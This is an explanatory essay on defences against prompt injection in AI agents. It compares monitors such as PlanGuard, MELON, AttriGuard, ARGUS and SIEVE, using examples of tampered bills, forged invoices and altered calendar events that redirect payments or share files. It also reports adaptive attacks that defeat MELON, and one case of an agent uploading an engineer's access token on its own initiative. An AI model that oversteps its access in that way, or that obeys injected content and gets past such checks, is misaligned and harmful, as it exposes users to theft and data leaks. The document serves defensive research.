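Even an odd plan doesn't show that anyone steered the planner. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster, which Anthropic attributes to the agent's own overeagerness. A monitor would have been right to block the upload but wrong to report an attack.

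### Does the cause matter?

According to Anthropic, the monitor doesn't need to know why an agent might take a dangerous action. Anthropic lists four possible reasons: the agent is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an injection hijacks it, or it has a goal of its own. In all four cases, the defence is to block the action.

This reply is strong because it replaces a question about two runs with a question about one. A monitor can check each plan separately for anything the user wouldn't want, so Schneider's result no longer rules out the test. The reply also avoids the false alarms that even a perfect detector of influence would raise whenever an agent correctly copied an account number from an honest bill, since the bill influenced the plan.

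The reply is completely right for the request "send 500 euros to this account", because a payment to any other account is wrong whether a web page suggested it or the planner mistyped a digit.

For the electricity bill, the reply only changes which fact is missing. To detect harm rather than steering, the monitor needs the account owner's identity instead of the plan that an honest bill would have produced. The owner's identity is much easier to obtain and would also expose a number that the planner misread. But U and P don't contain it, and the statistical limit applies to telling harmful plans from harmless ones just as it does to telling steered plans from honest ones. With eight equally likely payees, the limit is 0 for detecting harm too.

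Making the monitor more cautious doesn't solve this. If Anthropic's monitor strictly applied its default rule against the agent's own choices, it would block every bill payment, legitimate ones as well as thefts. Asking the user each time would work if the user knew the company's account number, but most people would have to look at the bill.

The cause matters more after the monitor refuses a plan. If the planner misread a digit, it should try again, and its next plan will probably be correct. If the bill steered it, the bill is still in its context, and every new attempt gives the thief another chance. The right response is then to discard what the planner has read and warn the user about the bill. A monitor that judges only the action can't choose between these responses. Unless something else identifies the bill as the source, the next agent to read it faces the same attack.

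## What does comparing the plan with a clean one add?

Comparing an agent's plan with a clean one catches most attacks that make the planner use a tool the request doesn't call for. It adds very little when the request relies on outside content for a value, because the clean plan has a gap where that value should be. Defences that also read the untrusted text can fill some of these gaps, but they also fail when an attacker controls everything the user told the agent to follow.

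### Substitutes for the missing run

A monitor that sees only one run can't tell whether hidden text changed it, so several defences produce a second run to compare. The ideal comparison would be with π(U, X₀), the plan the same planner would make after reading X₀, an honest version of the text. Nobody has X₀, so each defence uses a substitute.

One substitute is a reference plan made from the user's request alone, as in PlanGuard. Another is a replay, in which the planner runs again with one of its inputs changed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) masks the request, while *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request and rewrites the outside content.

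| Defence | What the second run is based on | Sign of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PlanGuard | U alone | the agent's call doesn't fit the reference plan |
| MELON | X, with a neutral task in place of U | both runs contain the same call |
| AttriGuard | U and a rewritten X | the call disappears in the second run |

A reference plan depends only on U, so a monitor that uses one can stay input-blind. The reference plan can't raise the statistical limit on what the monitor detects, because a monitor that has U could write that plan itself, and its verdict still depends only on U, P and chance. The comparison can still help a weak monitor make better use of U and P.

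A replay supplies more information, because the planner reads X again. But X then shapes both runs, and an attacker who knows the defence can try to control how they compare.

Running a program twice to control information flow is an older idea. Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens proposed secure multi-execution in 2010, mainly to protect secrets. The system runs one copy of a program for public outputs and another for secret ones. When the public copy tries to read a secret, it gets a default value instead, such as a blank. Only the public copy can write public outputs, so those outputs can't depend on a secret, whatever the program does.

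To protect against sabotage, a designer would give the copy that makes payments the blank instead of the hidden text. That copy would make the right payment for "send 500 euros to this account", but for "pay my latest electricity bill" it would read a blank bill and have no account to pay.

PlanGuard and the replay defences are looser than this. They only compare the second run's plan with the original, and carry out the original if the two are close enough. Whoever wrote the hidden text can therefore choose any plan that passes the comparison. If the plan must match a reference plan exactly, the text can prevent the payment but not otherwise control it. If the comparison accepts any account number, the text has about 60 bits of control.

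### PlanGuard's reference plans

*PlanGuard* makes its reference plan with a planning model that sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It blocks any call to a tool that isn't in the plan, and a second model reviews calls whose arguments don't exactly match the plan's.

The test used InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases. The attacks in one subset cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and those in the other steal data. Both the agent and PlanGuard used DeepSeek-V3.2. Because current models refuse many injected commands, the researchers told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool's output. Without a defence, 56.9% of direct-harm attacks and 88.7% of data-theft attacks succeeded, an average of 72.8%, while none succeeded with PlanGuard.

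Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but at a high price:

| | Harmless cases wrongly blocked, direct-harm subset | Harmless cases wrongly blocked, data-theft subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact matching alone | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| With the second model | 0.97% | 3.28% |

The wrongly blocked calls often differed from the reference plan only in format. For example, one model might write a date as "last_week" and the other as "lastweek".

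The second model also reads the agent's reasoning, which hidden text can shape, so PlanGuard's isolation is incomplete. The PlanGuard paper says an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into an argument such as a date, because format checks would reject it. This is reasonable for dates and account numbers, but the agent's reasoning has no format to check. The paper doesn't test attacks aimed at the second model.

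The 0% result also depends on the benchmark. InjecAgent uses 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attacks, so an attack can usually be recognized by the tool it calls. In a comparison of benchmarks, Weng and colleagues list InjecAgent as having no context-dependent tasks and no attacks tailored to the surrounding content. The test therefore provides very little evidence about misuse of a tool that the task needs. The PlanGuard paper acknowledges that the system can't verify the argument values when a user asks the agent to pay a bill contained in an email.

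### Letting the plan change

An honest agent may also need to depart from its plan because of something it reads. According to *APEX* (2026), a defence with a fixed plan must then either refuse the legitimate deviation and fail the task, or judge the deviation against content the attacker has shaped.

In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent draws a graph of its tool calls before it reads any outside content, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's result. It then runs the calls, filling in missing arguments as results arrive. It can add calls that only read, but none that change anything. An and colleagues consider the extra reads safe, although a request for a web page can carry stolen data in the address. They also advise users not to ask an agent to act on outside content at all, for example by paying whatever bills a to-do list contains, but this would rule out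 much of what people want agents to do.

They also noticed that an attack can reuse a tool that is already in the graph, so they added a decoy call. Before the agent fills in a missing argument, the software prompts it to handle any instructions it has found by making a separate call. The software doesn't run this call but reports that it succeeded. Because the injected instruction then appears to have been handled, the agent is more likely to fill in the value the user wanted. The decoy doesn't protect against an altered account number, because that isn't an instruction.

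*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows more deviations. It starts by turning the request into an expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments. It accepts unplanned calls that only read data. If an unplanned call would change data or contact an outsider, a model judges whether it fits the user's intent, and DRIFT asks the user about any call that doesn't. In the tests, these questions counted as refusals. Another model reads every tool output and removes instructions that conflict with the request, so DRIFT as a whole isn't input-blind. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, DRIFT reduced attack success from 30.7% to 1.4%.

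### Replaying with the request masked

MELON relies on the observation that when an injection succeeds, the agent's next action depends mostly on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. At each step, the planner runs a second time on the same tool outputs, with the user's request replaced by a neutral task, such as summarizing the outputs and following any instructions in them. If both runs produce a similar call, the tool outputs alone were probably enough to cause it, and MELON stops the agent. MELON also keeps a record of the second run's earlier calls, because a planner with no user task to finish first may follow an injection sooner than the original run does.

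With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%.

MELON raised nine false alarms on the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not errors. They have a point, since anyone who can edit the list can command the agent. But MELON raises the alarm whether or not anyone has tampered with the list, so the alarm can't distinguish a safe list from a dangerous one.

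The electricity bill causes a similar problem, because even a genuine bill is a request for payment. If the planner pays the bill during the replay, MELON blocks the payment even when the bill is genuine. If it doesn't, MELON lets the payment through, whichever account is on the bill. Either way, MELON will probably give the genuine bill and the altered one the same verdict. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that MELON did no better than no defence against attacks that alter a parameter.

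Zhu and colleagues call MELON a provable defence. Their proof covers a version with n replays, each using a different neutral task. If an attack's expected similarity score μ is above the alarm threshold θ, then

chance of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 replays and a gap of 0.2 between μ and θ, the bound is about 0.03%. This bound assumes the scores are independent, even though all the replays use the same model and text. It also assumes μ is fixed, but an attacker can look for text that lowers it.

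That was a serious weakness in tests by He and colleagues, who gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed attacks had never succeeded against MELON in these cases, but the adaptive ones succeeded in 82% of them, and in 90% with 500 attempts.

### Replaying with the content rewritten

AttriGuard did much better in the same test. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases, both after 200 attempts and after 500. He et al. developed AttriGuard, so outside tests would be more convincing, but the gap is very large.

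AttriGuard's replay keeps the user's request and the record of the agent's past actions. A separate model rewrites the outside content to weaken any instructions while keeping the facts. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and commands into descriptions of what the text contains. A stricter setting, used against the adaptive attacks, also plays down any reasons in the text for taking an action. AttriGuard blocks a call if its tool doesn't appear in the replay and allows it if the whole call appears unchanged. If only the arguments differ, another model compares the calls with the user's request.

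None of the usual fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against any of the four models tested. The agent took about three times as long to finish. Before the test, He and colleagues removed four of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. Most of the exclusions involved tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine an action, which they treat as outside the defence's scope.

Every adaptive attack that got through was meant to make the agent open a particular website. Opening a website is a plausible step in many tasks, so the attacker could suggest it in the text without giving an order.

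An altered account number should get past AttriGuard even more easily. The rewriting is meant to preserve amounts and recipients, because a legitimate payment needs them. The false number would therefore appear in both runs, and AttriGuard would allow the payment as an exact match.

### Influence and permission

A replay measures whether outside text influenced a call, but the user may have wanted that influence. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested how badly this affects a defence. They built 24 cases in which an agent takes an action the user has authorized, such as a transfer to Alice. In one version the user supplies the account number, and in the other a legitimate tool supplies the same number. They then removed the sources one at a time to measure how much the action depended on each, a method based on a defence called CausalArmor.

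In all 24 cases, the action looked more like an attack when the number came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with one the user hadn't authorized, such as paying Mallory. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms, the alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorized actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with another.

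AttriGuard also received calls based on the same cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized calls and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. With only 24 cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the unauthorized calls appeared unchanged in the replay and so passed without further review.

AttriGuard did better when the agent worked through whole tasks. When outside text contradicted the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. After most correct blocks, the agent went back and did what the user had asked. So the defence can be useful even if its individual verdicts are unreliable.

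### Tests on context-dependent tasks

Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a benchmark for requests like the one about the electricity bill. It has 40 context-dependent tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat, each with eight attacks, for a total of 320 attacks. The attacks fit the surrounding content and include false argument values, invented conditions, misleading messages from other agents and altered workflows.

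Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SIEVE*, a paper since updated with models from 2026, compared four defences on AgentLure. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% |
| IPIGuard | 2.81% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 6.56% | 82.5% | 40.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.69% | 90.0% | 39.1% |
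| SIEVE | 5.94% | 97.5% | 43.8% |

IPIGuard's fixed plan stopped the most attacks, but the agent failed 23 of the 40 tasks even when nobody attacked it. The other three defences read the untrusted text and left the agent far more useful. The differences between them are small. SIEVE let through 19 attacks and DRIFT 21, and SIEVE completed three more attack-free tasks than ARGUS.

Even with SIEVE, the agent completed fewer than half of its tasks under attack, so an attacker who can't redirect a payment can still often stop the agent from making it.

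Weng and colleagues, who developed ARGUS, report better results for it in their own paper. Attack success fell from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent completed 87.5% of the clean tasks, compared with 92.5% without a defence. The main known difference is that they ran both the agent and ARGUS on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each paper ranks its own defence first on a score that combines security with usefulness, so neither ranking settles which is better.

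Neither comparison tested a capable input-blind monitor. The closest is ToolFilter, which lists the permitted tools based on the request alone. In Weng and colleagues' test, it reduced attack success to 8.8%, but the agent completed only 65.0% of the clean tasks.

### How ARGUS and SIEVE use the untrusted text

ARGUS keeps a graph of what the agent read and did, in order. Whenever new text arrives, a model divides it into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous. For example, if an electricity bill includes a demand for a second transfer as a service charge, and nothing the agent saw earlier supports the charge, the model marks the demand as anomalous.

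The agent can still read the note, but ARGUS doesn't accept it as a reason for an action. When the agent proposes a payment, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages it came from. It then checks whether the benign passages alone justify the payment and whether the payment stays within the user's request. The bill payment passes both checks, while the second transfer fails the first.

Much of the protection comes from reading the text closely. When Weng and colleagues switched off the marking and treated all text as benign, attack success rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defence. The checks against the user's request were still running, so on these tasks they stopped few attacks by themselves.

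SIEVE uses the text more sparingly. Before the agent starts, a model draws up a graph of expected calls from the request and notes whether each argument should be a value the user stated, a named field in an earlier result, or something the agent has to find in free text. For the first two kinds, ordinary code checks that the agent used the right value, so no wording in the text can change how the check works. If a bill has a labelled account field, this check catches a misread digit, which an input-blind monitor can't do. It also catches a payment to an account that appears only in a note.

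Anything the code can't settle goes to a model that reads the relevant evidence, with instructions to treat it as a source of facts and never of permission. SIEVE combines four scores between 0 and 1:

total = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × reliability of source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

SIEVE approves the action if the total is at least 0.8, blocks it if the total is 0.5 or below, and asks the user if the total falls in between. A bank transfer has the maximum risk of 1, so the last term of its total is zero. If relevance is 0.8 and reliability is 0.5, the model has to score the transfer's necessity at about 0.96 for SIEVE to approve it without asking the user.

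In both defences, a model reads the attacker's text, so attackers can tailor their text to that model. In tests where the attackers knew how the defence worked and rewrote each attack once, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9% against ARGUS and from 5.94% to 7.5% against SIEVE. The increases are small, but one rewrite is a weak test compared with the hundreds of attempts that broke MELON.

### Nineteen attacks with nothing to compare

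Liang and colleagues examined all 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE in the main test. In each, the user had asked the agent to do whatever a source such as an email, calendar event or document specified, and the attacker had replaced all the legitimate task content in that source.

In one case, the user told the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event for an introductory meeting. In the attacker's version of the event, the action item was to share a budget file with an outsider and give that person edit access. SIEVE's model read the event, found that the action matched what the user had delegated, and approved it. The original description no longer existed anywhere the agent could look. Liang and colleagues add that even the user might not have known which instruction was genuine.

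ARGUS has the same weakness. Weng and colleagues describe a forged invoice that listed only the attacker's account. Every step from the invoice to the payment was consistent, so ARGUS had nothing to flag.

An input-blind monitor is at a disadvantage when an attacker adds a demand to an honest bill, because a monitor that reads the bill can notice that the demand conflicts with the honest part. If the attacker replaces the bill, or cleanly changes its only account number, reading it doesn't help. The input-blind monitor is then no worse off, and the attacker has less opportunity to persuade it.

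### Outside anchors

Liang and colleagues conclude that such cases need an external trust anchor, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the content under suspicion. Write K for this evidence. The verdict becomes

V = m(U, P, K)

The monitor can remain blind to X, but K must come from a source that whoever wrote X can't change. An agent that confirms an account number on a website named in the bill hasn't checked it independently, because someone who forged the bill could also have built the website.

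Weng and colleagues suggest signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons between independent records. For the electricity bill, the options might look like this:

| Anchor | What the monitor can check | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record of past payments | whether the user has paid this company at this account before | the first bill from a new supplier has no history |
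| Digital signature | whether the company's key signed this account number | a thief who breaks into the company can sign a false bill |
| Bank's record of the account owner | whether the owner's name matches the company's | a thief may register a similar name |
| Question to the user | whether the user recognizes the payee | the user may not know the right account |

A signature works well with an input-blind monitor. Ordinary software can verify the signature, extract the account number and pass on only that number, so the monitor never receives the bill's free text. But the software must already have the electricity company's key, or a thief could sign a forged bill with his own key.

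Signatures are less useful when the user tells the agent to act on a message that anyone may send. A stranger can send a meeting invitation with a valid signature and use it to request the budget file. The signature shows who wrote the invitation, but the user still has to decide whose instructions the agent may follow.

Asking the user helps only if the user can answer. In SIEVE's tests, a model played the user and was given only the original request, so it often couldn't have supplied the missing detail. Real users know more, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and a wrong account number is much harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

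The wording of the question probably matters a lot. "Approve this payment of 80 euros?" gives the user no reason to hesitate, but adding "This isn't the account you paid last month" would. The software needs a payment record to write that. The software, rather than the planner, should also write the question, because a steered planner could give an innocent reason for the change.

A company that really has changed banks will set off the same warning. The user can check by phoning the company, using the number on an old bill rather than the new one.
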